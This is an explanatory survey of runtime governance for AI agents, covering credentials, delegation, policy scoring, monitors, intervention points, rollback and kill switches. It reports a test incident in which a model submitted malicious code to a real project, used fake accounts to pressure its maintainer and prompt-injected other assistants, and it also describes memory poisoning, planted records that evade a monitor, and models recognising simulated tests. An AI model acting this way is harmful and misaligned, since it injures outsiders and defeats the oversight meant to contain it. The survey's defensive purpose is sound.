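Unknown actions are easier to find, because an agent reveals them by trying. If a support agent calls a refund function that the company's policy doesn't define, Aurite's system refuses and records the call, and an operator can then decide whether to define refunds and under what conditions. Aurite keeps one entry for each type of action in each organisation, however often agents attempt it, because an agent, unlike most people, may keep retrying after a refusal and could fill a log that recorded every attempt.

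The entry contains the names of the arguments, such as "customer" and "amount", but never their values. Since the action is undefined, nobody has decided which of its fields are sensitive, and recording values could turn a log of refused requests into an unprotected store of bank details. Aurite's table has no column for values, so a mistaken setting can't cause them to be recorded. The drawback is that the operator learns an agent tried to issue a refund but not whether it was for €5 or €50,000. The protection also assumes that argument names come from the tool's definition. If an agent could invent them, it could put a customer's details in a name.

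### When the identity is valid but the agent has changed

Suppose the report agent loads the description of its price-lookup tool from an outside server, and someone edits the description to tell the model to include customer names in every search. The program still runs under the same account and from the same place on disk, so SPIRE gives it the same credential. It would also get the same credential if someone changed the prompt template or the model behind the agent.

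One remedy is to sign the descriptions. *aiAuthZ* cites a scheme called ETDI, which authenticates versioned tool definitions for MCP. A company could use it to refuse any version it hasn't approved. But a signature shows who published a description and that nobody has altered it since, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher.

Permissions can also expand without any tampering. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its definition, and they list a changed prompt or model among the reasons to revoke a credential. This could heavily burden teams that edit prompts every day unless they automate most approvals.

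Oswal and Cadeddu consider it an unsolved problem to tell whether a failure happened because the model chose badly, someone manipulated a tool description or an attacker compromised a software component. Identity and authorisation records alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, because they would look the same in each case.

### Revoking authority during a task

In Aurite's design, revoking an identity means not renewing its credential. With SPIRE's default settings, a certificate could remain usable for up to an hour afterward, which is a long time for an agent that makes hundreds of calls, so Aurite's system also checks its kill switch at every request.

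Delegation makes revocation harder. Tallam's chain records the permissions each principal held when they delegated, so if a manager loses payment rights at noon, the manager's agents may keep them until their own permissions expire. *AGENTCAP* addresses this by checking every link for revocation each time it verifies a chain, without reusing earlier results. Revoking the planner therefore disables the executor at the next check. Bucci and colleagues note that a revocation and a request can still cross in transit, and no design entirely removes that race condition.

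Knowing when to revoke a credential is also hard. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting with valid credentials after the reason for its task has gone. If the sales manager cancels the quarterly report but nobody updates the credential server, the server will keep renewing the agent's credential overnight. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track the life of a task separately from the life of a credential. AAuth, a draft protocol, has an object that represents the task, but the protocol doesn't yet support attenuated delegation.

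### Delegation between organisations

Suppose the report agent asks a partner company's agent for sales figures. SPIRE servers can be configured to recognise identities issued by another organisation, so the partner can verify which program is calling. The partner still has to decide whether the agent really acts for a sales manager, and what a sales manager at another firm is entitled to see. Surapani and colleagues list further open questions, including how quickly partners learn of a revocation, how much of the delegation chain to disclose and who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm.

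Standards cover only parts of this. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that workload identity is the most mature part and judges that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. Work to connect workload identity with OAuth is unfinished. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), the method for using SPIFFE identities to authenticate programs to OAuth servers is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

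### When the principal can no longer supervise

Every delegation chain discussed so far starts with someone who could step in. Suppose instead that a man whose agent pays his bills and manages his savings has a stroke. His credentials remain valid, and the agent continues as before. It might also accept new instructions that he is no longer fit to give.

Bucci and colleagues propose that the governing system account for the principal's condition before each action, and they distinguish five states. In the normal state, the principal's current instructions apply. If he is temporarily unavailable, his earlier instructions stand. If he is impaired, the system accepts no new instructions and allows only what he approved in advance for that situation. If he is unresponsive, authority passes to someone he designated. If he is permanently incapacitated, a legal instrument such as a power of attorney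 takes full effect.

The system would infer these states from signs such as whether the person responds and behaves as usual. This is the weakest part of the proposal, since someone who ignores his messages for a week may be ill or on holiday. If the system misses an impairment, the agent is left open to manipulation, and if it wrongly detects one, a competent person loses control of his own affairs. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to decide which state a person is in.

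## What must be known before an action is allowed?

Suppose the report agent has proved its identity, the sales manager has authorised it to email partners, and it now proposes to send the finished report. Whether the company should allow the email still depends on which records the agent has read, what the message contains and what the company's other agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues express this as a mathematical function, which makes it easy to compare how much information each safeguard uses.

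### The policy function

They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose output is the probability that a proposed action would violate that policy. It has four inputs:

- A is the agent, together with what the company recorded when registering it, such as its owner, purpose and risk class.
- P is the execution path so far.
- s* is the proposed action. The function can use its type and arguments but not its result, since the action hasn't happened yet.
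- Σ is the shared governance state, the ledger of facts about all the company's agents. Most policies ignore it.

A policy must give the same output for the same inputs so that an auditor can recompute a past decision from the log. A language model therefore can't serve as the policy, because it may judge the same email differently each time. A company can still consult one, but Kaptein and colleagues would treat that as a step in the path.

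Ordinary access control is a simple policy function that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't. It can't detect the report agent's leak because it ignores P, Σ and the action's arguments.

An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy function, because nothing compares the proposed action with it. The instruction also may not reach the model. In controlled replays, *Ghost in the Context* (2026) found that when a policy was stored as ordinary history, software that trims an agent's history could drop the policy or replace it with a weaker summary.

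Someone has to write these functions, but a general-purpose assistant receives requests that no compliance officer foresaw. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. A list of permitted tools has to include reading transactions and sending money, which lets a hijacked agent pay any amount to anyone. Nobody can specify the right recipient in the rule beforehand, because the agent has to read the transactions to find out who it is.

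In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system, built mainly at Google, in which a separate language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to read the transactions first, and would then allow a payment only if the recipient is a sender on last week's list and the amount is also on that list. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tools' documentation but no outside content, so a planted email can't change the policy.

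Tiffany and colleagues then checked whether an attacker in full control of the agent could complete an attack without breaking the policy. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, and 62–85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A vague request still produces a permissive policy, and some requests are unavoidably vague. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it in after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can write to the list may therefore be able to influence what the agent is allowed to do.

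### Combining the scores

A company will have many policies. Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into one score for the proposed action:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The product has one factor for each policy, which is the probability that the action complies with that policy. The whole product is meant to be the probability that the action complies with all the policies, and v is meant to be the probability that it violates at least one.

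For example, one of their policies limits the length of a task with a score that rises steadily to 1 at a maximum number of steps. Another guards against data leaks. If an action sends data outside the company, the policy's score is the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read, divided by the maximum on the sensitivity scale. For all other actions, the score is 0.

Suppose the report agent proposes its email at step 20 of at most 100 and has read nothing sensitive. The first policy gives 0.2 and the second gives 0, so v = 0.2. If the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 6 out of 10, the second policy gives 0.6 and

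v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The agent, the email and the permissions are the same in both cases, but an earlier step more than tripled the score. The company sets the thresholds at which an action is allowed, held for a person to review, or blocked.

The multiplication is valid only if violations of different policies are independent. Without that assumption, the true probability can be anywhere from the largest single score to the sum of the scores, here 0.6 to 0.8. The range widens quickly with more policies. Ten policies at 0.1 each give a combined score of about 0.65, but the true probability could be 0.1, if all ten are always violated together, or 1, if exactly one policy is violated every time. It is probably closer to 0.1 if all ten policies concern customer data and are triggered by the same database read.

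Kaptein and colleagues write that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but they list as an open problem that many low scores together might block an action that no single policy would block. They recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its scores before letting it block actions.

The individual scores also aren't probabilities, which is a more basic problem. An email doesn't have a 20% chance of breaking a rule just because the agent has reached step 20 of 100. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their reference implementation, Kyvvu's product, treats scores as indications of severity. To calibrate them, a company would have to check that about 70% of the actions scored 0.7 are violations. That requires many human-labelled execution paths and agreement on what a violation is.

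*NEXUS* (2026) trained a risk scorer for agents' plans and then adjusted its outputs to match observed frequencies more closely. This substantially reduced the error, but the test set had only 128 cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a particular error rate below a stated level. The guarantee holds only if the examples resemble live use, so a new tool or kind of task could invalidate it. The score also has to cover the whole run, because *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) shows that a threshold based on the final answer alone doesn't control the risk of failures in earlier steps.

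Many companies could avoid the need for calibration and independence by using only yes-or-no rules, such as whether a person has approved the action. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be of this kind. If every policy returns 0 or 1, the formula blocks an action exactly when at least one rule forbids it.

### A budget for violations

Blocking every action would prevent all violations but make the agents useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore ask a company to maximise the expected value of its agents' completed work while keeping the expected total of their final violation scores at or below a risk budget, B. A budget of 0.1 is supposed to mean that the company tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. A risk officer could then set B according to how damaging a violation would be.

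If the scores are uncalibrated, B no longer has this meaning. A harmless report that finishes at step 20 of 100 scores 0.2 for its length alone, twice the budget.

Another problem is that the budget counts only the score at a task's last step. Suppose the company lets the 0.68 email go through and the agent then saves a local copy of the report at step 21. Saving a file sends nothing outside, so the leak policy returns 0 and the budget counts the task as 0.21 instead of 0.68. A company could fix this by carrying the highest score forward. It would also have to decide which tasks to stop when the budget runs out, because the framework doesn't specify this.

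### Replacing the path with a few facts

Checking a whole path before every action would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues instead use a state vector, a short list of values that the governing system updates after each step. For the report agent, it might contain the highest sensitivity read so far (6), whether a person has approved anything (no) and the number of steps taken (20). Each update takes the same small amount of time however long the path is, and the vector contains everything their example policies need from earlier steps. *ActGov* (2026) similarly reduces an agent's history to a fixed set of records, including one of duties the agent hasn't yet carried out.

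The drawback is that policies can't use anything the designer left out of the vector. For example, Kaptein and colleagues' approval rule checks only whether a human approval appears somewhere in the path. A manager who approved an email to one partner would also allow emails to all the others.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact recipient and amount. The paper describes two recorded banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in a planted email. Both runs use the same tools in the same order, so a state vector that recorded only which tools the agent had used would be the same for both.

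A rule that flagged every transfer raised an alarm on 44% of harmless banking runs and 79% of successful attacks. When Kekatos and colleagues limited it to transfers to unknown payees, it raised an alarm on 24% of harmless runs and still caught 70% of attacks. The sample had only 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also produced fewer false alarms across 700 harmless runs pooled from many models.

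The new rule was vulnerable because an attacker can write into the history it relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an entry in the account records, the rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. When they then required the payee's name to come from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, the evasion rate fell to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still evade the rule.

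The state vector therefore needs to record each fact and its source. A test without an attacker wouldn't reveal this need, because the two versions of the rule behaved identically on the ordinary runs.

### What the system has to record

The governing system can only update these facts if the harness reports the relevant events. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a governance framework developed at the bank Barclays, divide them into three types:

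| Type | Examples | Possible use for the report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Starting a plan, setting a goal, reading memory | Notice that its goal has changed from writing a report to editing customer accounts |
| Action | Calling a tool or an outside service, requesting authorisation | Refuse an external email after a confidential read |
| Coordination | Messaging another agent, creating a sub-agent, escalating to a person | Follow customer data into a task that the agent delegates |

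Each event also records which agent produced it, the agent's risk tier and the policies that apply. MI9 uses the events to track sequences. In one example, a rule is violated unless a manager's approval arrives within 60 seconds of a bank transfer. If the transfer takes effect at the start of those 60 seconds, the rule can report an unapproved payment but can't prevent it.

How much a company can record depends on its software. Wang and colleagues note that frameworks such as LangChain let a monitor attach to many points in the loop, while OpenAI's toolkit mainly exposes actions. Cognitive events also vary in reliability. The harness carries out memory reads itself and can log them as facts, but a goal may be only a sentence the model wrote, which a planted instruction can change. It seems safer to use stated goals as warnings and to base refusals on actions.

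In its evaluation on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to missing cognitive events. But Gemini models wrote the scenarios and monitoring logs and scored the results, so the figures are weak evidence of how the systems would perform with real agents.

A log of tool calls can also miss what happens inside a call. If the report agent runs a Python script, the log may show one step even though the script reads a file and contacts an outside server. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that observes these effects directly and attaches labels that follow data from one file or program to the next. One rule about confidential data can therefore apply however many files or programs the data passes through. With a single policy for all tasks, the system blocked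 every attack within its scope and raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless runs.

Public test data lacks much of the information such rules need. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs, and no real timestamps in any of the three security benchmarks they audited. AgentDojo's format makes approval impossible because the user speaks only once, before the agent proposes any action. The researchers recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. The harness already has this information when it makes the call, so recording it should add little overhead.

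### Duties and exceptions

A score can show how strongly an action conflicts with a policy, but not what the agent must do afterwards. Suppose a company lets an agent install software on its servers provided that the head of security is told. It would be wrong either to forbid the installation or to allow it unconditionally.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules based on deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Its prototype, AgenticRei, has permissions and prohibitions like other policy engines. It also has obligations, which arise when the system permits an action, and dispensations, which waive an obligation.

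Their main example is an agent that makes payments for a company:

1. A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments by itself.
2. A permission allows such a payment if the agent presents an approval signed by the treasury authority that the policy names.
3. The permission carries an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days.
4. A dispensation waives the report if the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class.

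Separate priority rules let the permission override the prohibition and the dispensation override the obligation. Kaptein and colleagues' formula has no such rules. If one policy returns 1, the combined score is 1 whatever the others return, so someone would have to write the treasury exception into the prohibition. Explicit priorities are easier to audit. They also make it harder for a company to relax a limit without anyone taking responsibility, because raising the agent's payment limit becomes a recorded policy change.

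AgenticRei can also apply rules to categories. For example, a ban on reading protected health information covers a genetic test result if the company's data model classifies the result as a health record. The company doesn't have to write new rules for new kinds of records, but someone has to classify them correctly.

Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. AgenticRei automatically registers the duty and alerts someone if the deadline passes, but it relies on the agent to perform the duty. A result by Fred Schneider, cited in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), explains part of the difficulty. A monitor that can only halt a program can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Halting the payments agent would not get its report filed. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce more, so a company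 could have the governing system, rather than the agent, notify the head of security.

The prototype also only simulates the check on signed approvals. It evaluates each action using only the agent, action and resource, without the agent's earlier steps, so by itself it would miss the report agent's leak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that telemetry like MI9's could supply the missing signals.

### Allowing for what the system cannot see

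Even good records leave out the model's reasons, an attacker's plans and slow changes that no single run reveals. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that a governing system should estimate this hidden risk and leave a margin for it. It should allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, based on what the system has observed. U is the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, and SB is the risk that the system treats groups of people unequally. RG is the difference between how an action looks on its own and what it means as part of a sequence. The last term, ε, is a safety margin.

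An example used to illustrate RG involves five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 limit at which the bank requires a second approval, but together they total $24,000. In the worked calculation, the measure of drift barely changes and the overall health index stays high. A separate rule about repeated transfers blocks the fifth payment, after the first four have moved $19,200, although the conditions listed for that rule were met at the third.

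This example weakens the argument because the transfers were all observable in the execution path, and an ordinary rule about sequences caught them. Drift and unequal treatment are better examples of hidden risk because they appear only across many runs. In a second calculation, a loan agent's refusal rate for a minority group rises slowly from 12% to 38% over 500 applications, while every decision passes its checks. A system that tracks the trend intervenes after 300 applications, about 108 applications earlier than a standard statistical test would have raised an alarm.

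Both cases are calculations with assumed numbers, and the paper reports no measurements. Its software, RiskGate, uses a weighted average of several indicators and a separate check on sequences instead of computing the inequality directly. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but the settings they give penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss. They also concede that an attacker who knew which patterns the system tracked could vary the amounts or recipients, which its drift measure ignores. The sensible part of the proposal, monitoring trends across runs as well as single paths, doesn't depend on the formula.

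### Limiting what the agent reads

All these checks become easier if the agent never receives material it doesn't need. The report agent can't leak the customer list if it hasn't read it. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore puts a check before retrieval, where policy limits which documents an agent may search. Tallam considers a filter on the agent's output too late, because by then the material has shaped the agent's plan.

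Models don't reliably check whether they are entitled to data before reading it. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents did office tasks that required this check, and they often read the data first. When given a checklist of what to verify, every model passed between 97% and 100% of these tasks, so the models could apply the rule but often didn't notice that it applied. A checklist is easy to add and worth having, but a model may not follow everything in its prompt, so a company that needs a guarantee has to block access to the data until the check passes.

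Someone must then decide what data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty because the exact needs may be unknown at the start. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark for what agents collect, counts an item as necessary only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it, which excludes material that merely confirms an answer. In a real company, the paper recommends that the workflow's owner decide what is necessary together with a privacy reviewer or similar expert, and that the agent have no say in the decision.

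Software can help narrow what an agent sees. *Minim* (2026) removes parts of a web page before the agent sees it. For a checkout task, it keeps the purchase button and drops the reviews and product descriptions. It kept about 12% of page elements on average. General language models prompted to do the same job kept 26–35% but preserved only slightly more of the useful content.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to credentials. Its system computes the agent's permissions when someone assigns the task. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But if the system misreads the request, the agent may receive too much access, or too little to finish the task.

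Long-term memory carries material from one task to another, but Kaptein and colleagues' state vector resets with each task. Suppose the report agent saves customer names on Monday and retrieves them for a partner email on Friday. Unless the memory store kept their sensitivity label, Friday's vector will show that the agent has read nothing confidential.

Memories can also go out of date. The report agent may remember that a customer agreed to share his details but not that he has since withdrawn his consent. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrate a rule under which consent counts for 24 hours, so an export passes 12 hours after consent but fails after 48. The rule catches old permissions but would miss a withdrawal within those 24 hours unless the system recorded it. They tested the rule on logs they wrote themselves, because the benchmarks had no timestamps.

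An attacker can use memory to delay a prompt injection. The agent reads a malicious web page, saves part of it as a useful note and acts on the note days later, when it is no longer reading the page. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that much earlier research assumed an attacker with direct access to the agent or its memory, whereas this attack needs only a page the agent will read. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

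Screening each note before the agent saves it helps mainly with openly harmful text. *MemPoison* (2026) also tested notes that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, and notes that stay inactive until a trigger appears. No single type of defence stopped all of them. A company can at least record where each note came from and have the policy function treat a note from an unknown website like the website itself.

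## How can an action be stopped, changed or undone?

If the score for the report agent's email is too high, some part of the system has to hold the email, change it, ask a person to decide, or repair the damage afterwards. Which of these is possible depends mostly on when the system intervenes.

### Before the action or after it

Oswal and Cadeddu call a decision a control if it comes before an action takes effect, and only a report if it comes later. Research on groups of software agents has older terms for this distinction. Regimentation blocks a forbidden action before it happens, and sanctioning penalises it afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to robots. Penalties can deter employees, who have to live with the consequences, but it is hard to see how they would deter an agent that exists for a single task.

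Detecting a violation is also easier than blocking it. When Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9, it detected almost every violation but blocked only 58% of attempts. Two combinations of existing tools blocked 12% and 2%. The scenarios were synthetic, so the exact rates mean little, but all three systems detected far more violations than they blocked.

A check before an action can still fail if the agent can skip it. In Aurite's design, the agent asks an authorisation service about each action and proceeds if the service permits it. If the report agent's process also holds the mail server password, a fault in the harness or a script the agent wrote could send the email without authorisation. The company can prevent this by keeping the password in the governing system, which sends the email itself after approving it. It could also configure the mail server to reject any message without an approval.

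### Telling a model is not stopping it

Agents can most easily skip a check that exists only as information in the prompt. After one of its own evaluations went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how effective such information is.

In July 2026, the UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberately on and the company's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with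 a prompt injection. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute's security team discovered the incident after the agents had acted, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then replayed the episode with simulated tools. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed its history into a summary, as harnesses commonly do on long tasks. They made up to 16 edits to the summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was working on the real internet. The model then carried on for up to 50 turns.

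Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. The model could interpret the information correctly when the researchers asked about it directly. About four edits were then enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition helped much more than the facts had, but it wasn't reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a developer would often put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

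The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, and the other three models did so in 7% of runs or fewer. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, the obstacles were a network block on outgoing mail and a captcha that prevented it from opening an account. Barriers outside the model therefore stopped some attacks that the model's own judgment would not have stopped.

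These results come from cybersecurity challenges with safeguards off, so the rates don't carry over to office work. Some models also identified the task as a possible alignment test, which may partly explain the lower rates for newer Claude models. But the replay is good evidence against relying on a model to act on what it has been told. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

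### Seven points in the agent's loop

A company that wants barriers outside the model has to decide where in the loop to put them. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies seven points at which a governing system could observe an agent and intervene. For the report agent, they would work like this:

1. Plan formation: the agent settles on its next steps. The system could reject a plan to read customer records and then email a partner before either step happens.
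2. Context retrieval: the agent searches for material. The system could limit the search to sales totals.
3. Tool selection: the agent chooses the mail tool. The system checks whether this agent may use it at this stage of the task.
4. Argument generation: the agent has composed the recipient, text and attachment but hasn't sent them. The system could check the address or rewrite the text.
5. Action commit: the email is about to leave. This is the last point at which the system can block it without having something to repair.
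6. Output return: a tool's response comes back. The system could remove suspicious text from a web page before the model reads it.
7. Audit emission: the system seals the record of the action and checks that it is complete.

Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful point at which to intervene, because the system can judge the whole sequence of actions and loses little by rejecting it. However, most current agent software offers the least explicit access at this point. An agent like Codex runs a single loop with no separate planning stage. Tallam describes the plan in such an agent as the text the model is about to generate, which nobody can inspect in advance. A company could require the agent to write out a plan first, but the model may depart from it after reading a tool's result, so the company would still have to check each action.

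Most existing systems intervene at action commit because the tool call provides a natural boundary. The call specifies exactly what the agent is about to do, but the system has the least information at this point about why. It can recover some of that information by monitoring earlier points, even if it doesn't intervene there.

### Six ways to intervene

Ordinary policy engines can only allow or deny a request. Tallam proposes six other responses, which the report agent can again illustrate.

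| Intervention | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until some question is settled | The email waits while the system rechecks the sales manager's authority |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority | A compliance officer decides whether the partner may have the report |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | The database tool can read only this quarter's sales |
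| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action | The system replaces customers' names with codes before the email leaves |
| Defer | Holds the action until a condition is met, up to a deadline | The email waits up to ten minutes for a virus scan of the attachment |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier state and reverses later effects | The system restores customer records that the agent overwrote |

Pausing and deferring are nearly the same. The main difference is that a deferred action always has a deadline, after which the system decides again and often escalates. Tallam treats an outright refusal as a pause that never ends, so it isn't on the list. In practice, returning a refusal that the model can read seems better. The report agent could then leave out the attachment and try again, whereas a suspended agent can't look for a permitted way to finish its task.

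When a policy engine narrows an agent's access, the system that issues the agent's credentials has to apply the change. Otherwise, the agent could keep its old token and still read the whole database.

Modifying an action carries a different risk, which is that the agent may not know what it actually did. In Tallam's design, the agent receives the rewritten action as if it had been the original. Suppose the system removes a confidential page from the report before it is emailed to the partner, and the agent then tells the sales manager that the partner has the full version. The email was safe, but the manager now believes something false, so it would be better to tell the agent what changed.

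Tallam argues that these six responses cover every decision such a system needs but offers no formal proof. The working code implements only the core of the policy engine, and the full system has yet to be tested with live agents. The list is a useful set of options, but nobody has yet measured its practical value.

### What can be undone

Rollback demands the most from the surrounding software. Tallam bases it on the saga pattern, an established way of handling long transactions. Developers split the transaction into smaller operations and pair each one with another that compensates for it. Before the agent acts, the system saves a checkpoint. If the agent then performs operations o₁, o₂ and o₃, the system can return to the checkpoint by carrying out

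o₃⁻¹, then o₂⁻¹, then o₁⁻¹,

where o⁻¹ is the operation that reverses o. If o₁ changed a customer's address, for example, o₁⁻¹ restores the old one.

Some actions can't be undone. An email can't be unsent, and a call to an outside service may set off effects that the caller can't reverse. Other actions are only partly reversible. A company can delete a meeting from its partners' calendars, but the partners may already have read the invitation. Leaks are also only partly reversible, because revoking a stolen password limits its use but doesn't erase what the thief has already learned. Tallam proposes that the company classify each type of action in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and allow irreversible ones only where a policy explicitly permits them.

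Even reversible actions become harder to undo once other agents have built on them. If a second agent has since updated the customer's record, restoring the old version could erase that update. Tallam suggests a standard database technique that detects such conflicts but doesn't work out how it would apply here.

The problem is more severe for robots because a collision can't be reversed. Their actions also take time, so a movement that was safe when it started can become unsafe before it finishes. Qin and colleagues tested a system that keeps monitoring actions after approving them. In 1,000 simulated trials, it was no better than other safeguards at stopping forbidden actions in advance. But when conditions changed during execution, it reduced how often the robot unsafely carried on from 100% to 22%, and 91% of its attempts at recovery succeeded. The five systems it was compared with detected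 nothing during execution. Its detection rate was only 61%, so monitoring an action in progress is a supplement to checking it beforehand.

### Rules about sequences

Some rules depend on the order and timing of several steps. MI9 expresses them as finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and particular events move it from one state to another. The rule about approving bank transfers, for example, becomes a machine with four states:

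| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent calls the bank-transfer tool | Waiting for approval |
| Waiting for approval | A manager approves within 60 seconds | Approved |
| Waiting for approval | 60 seconds pass without an approval | Violation |

The machine can apply this rule using only its current state and the time the wait began, so it doesn't have to reread the agent's path. MI9 runs a separate copy of the machine for each agent, and the time needed to process an event grows only with the number of active rules. Rules usually cover fewer than ten events, which also makes them easier for a human auditor to follow.

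To prevent an unapproved payment rather than only report it, the company would have to combine the sequence rule with a pause. The state machine would start when the agent requests the transfer, and the harness would hold the call until the machine reaches "Approved". MI9's separate authorisation component would have the same effect, because it can also require an approval before the action that depends on it.

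The company would also have to decide who counts as a manager. Wang and colleagues accept an approval from any agent with a manager's role, and that agent could be software. If the company wants a human to make the decision, it has to include that requirement in the rule.

Late messages cause another difficulty. Reports from different parts of the system may arrive out of order, so MI9 waits briefly and sorts them. Wang and colleagues write that a message that arrives after this wait may make the system miss a violation but will never cause a false alarm. This doesn't seem right for the bank transfer, where the violation is a missing approval. If the manager approves in time but the message arrives late, the machine will report a violation that didn't happen. A company that uses such rules to block actions should expect them to stop some legitimate work.

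### Four levels of containment

A violation may call for a response that lasts longer than one action. Shutting the agent down at once can cause damage of its own, for example by leaving a financial trade half finished, so MI9 has four levels of containment:

1. Closer monitoring: the agent keeps working, but the system records more and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention: the agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
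3. Tool restriction: the agent loses some of its tools or gets safer versions, such as a database connection that can read but not write.
4. Isolation: the agent moves to a controlled environment in which its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

The choice depends on the violation and on how much autonomy the agent has. MI9 rates an agent on autonomy, adaptability and continuity, which is its ability to keep information and work between sessions. Each rating covers four capabilities scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 12, and the overall index is the average of the three ratings as fractions of that maximum. If the report agent scored 6 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 3 for continuity, its index would be

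(6/12 + 3/12 + 3/12) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

This puts it in the second of four tiers (0.25 to 0.50). Agents in higher tiers face stronger containment for the same violation. The index measures an agent's capabilities but not what it has access to, so a simple agent with access to the payroll might score low. Wang and colleagues suggest also considering context, such as whether the agent deals with customers, and leave the details to each company.

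The levels shouldn't always be used in order. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task, which is a mistake if planted instructions have turned that task into theft. If a company suspects that someone has hijacked an agent, it should restrict the agent's tools immediately.

Isolation is meant to protect outsiders while letting the company study how the agent behaves. It can protect outsiders even if the agent recognises the simulation, but the study depends on the agent believing the simulation is real. In 89% of runs of AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. An agent that behaves well in isolation may therefore have noticed the simulation, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that the company can safely release it.

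### The kill switch

Aurite's kill switch lets an operator stop an agent completely. When the report agent requests permission to send an email, the authorisation service verifies the agent's identity, checks the switch and evaluates the policy in a single exchange. If an operator has turned the switch on, the service refuses the request, even if the email is harmless.

Every action waits for this check, so the check must be quick. Oswal and Cadeddu add that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. The same switch applies to Aurite's internal agents, such as the one that delivers evidence to customers.

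The switch prevents only actions that need a new authorisation. Suppose the service has allowed the report agent to run a script that emails 500 partners. If the operator turns on the switch after the tenth email, the script will send the other 490 unless each email needs its own authorisation. To stop the script, the operator would also have to end its process or cut off its network access.

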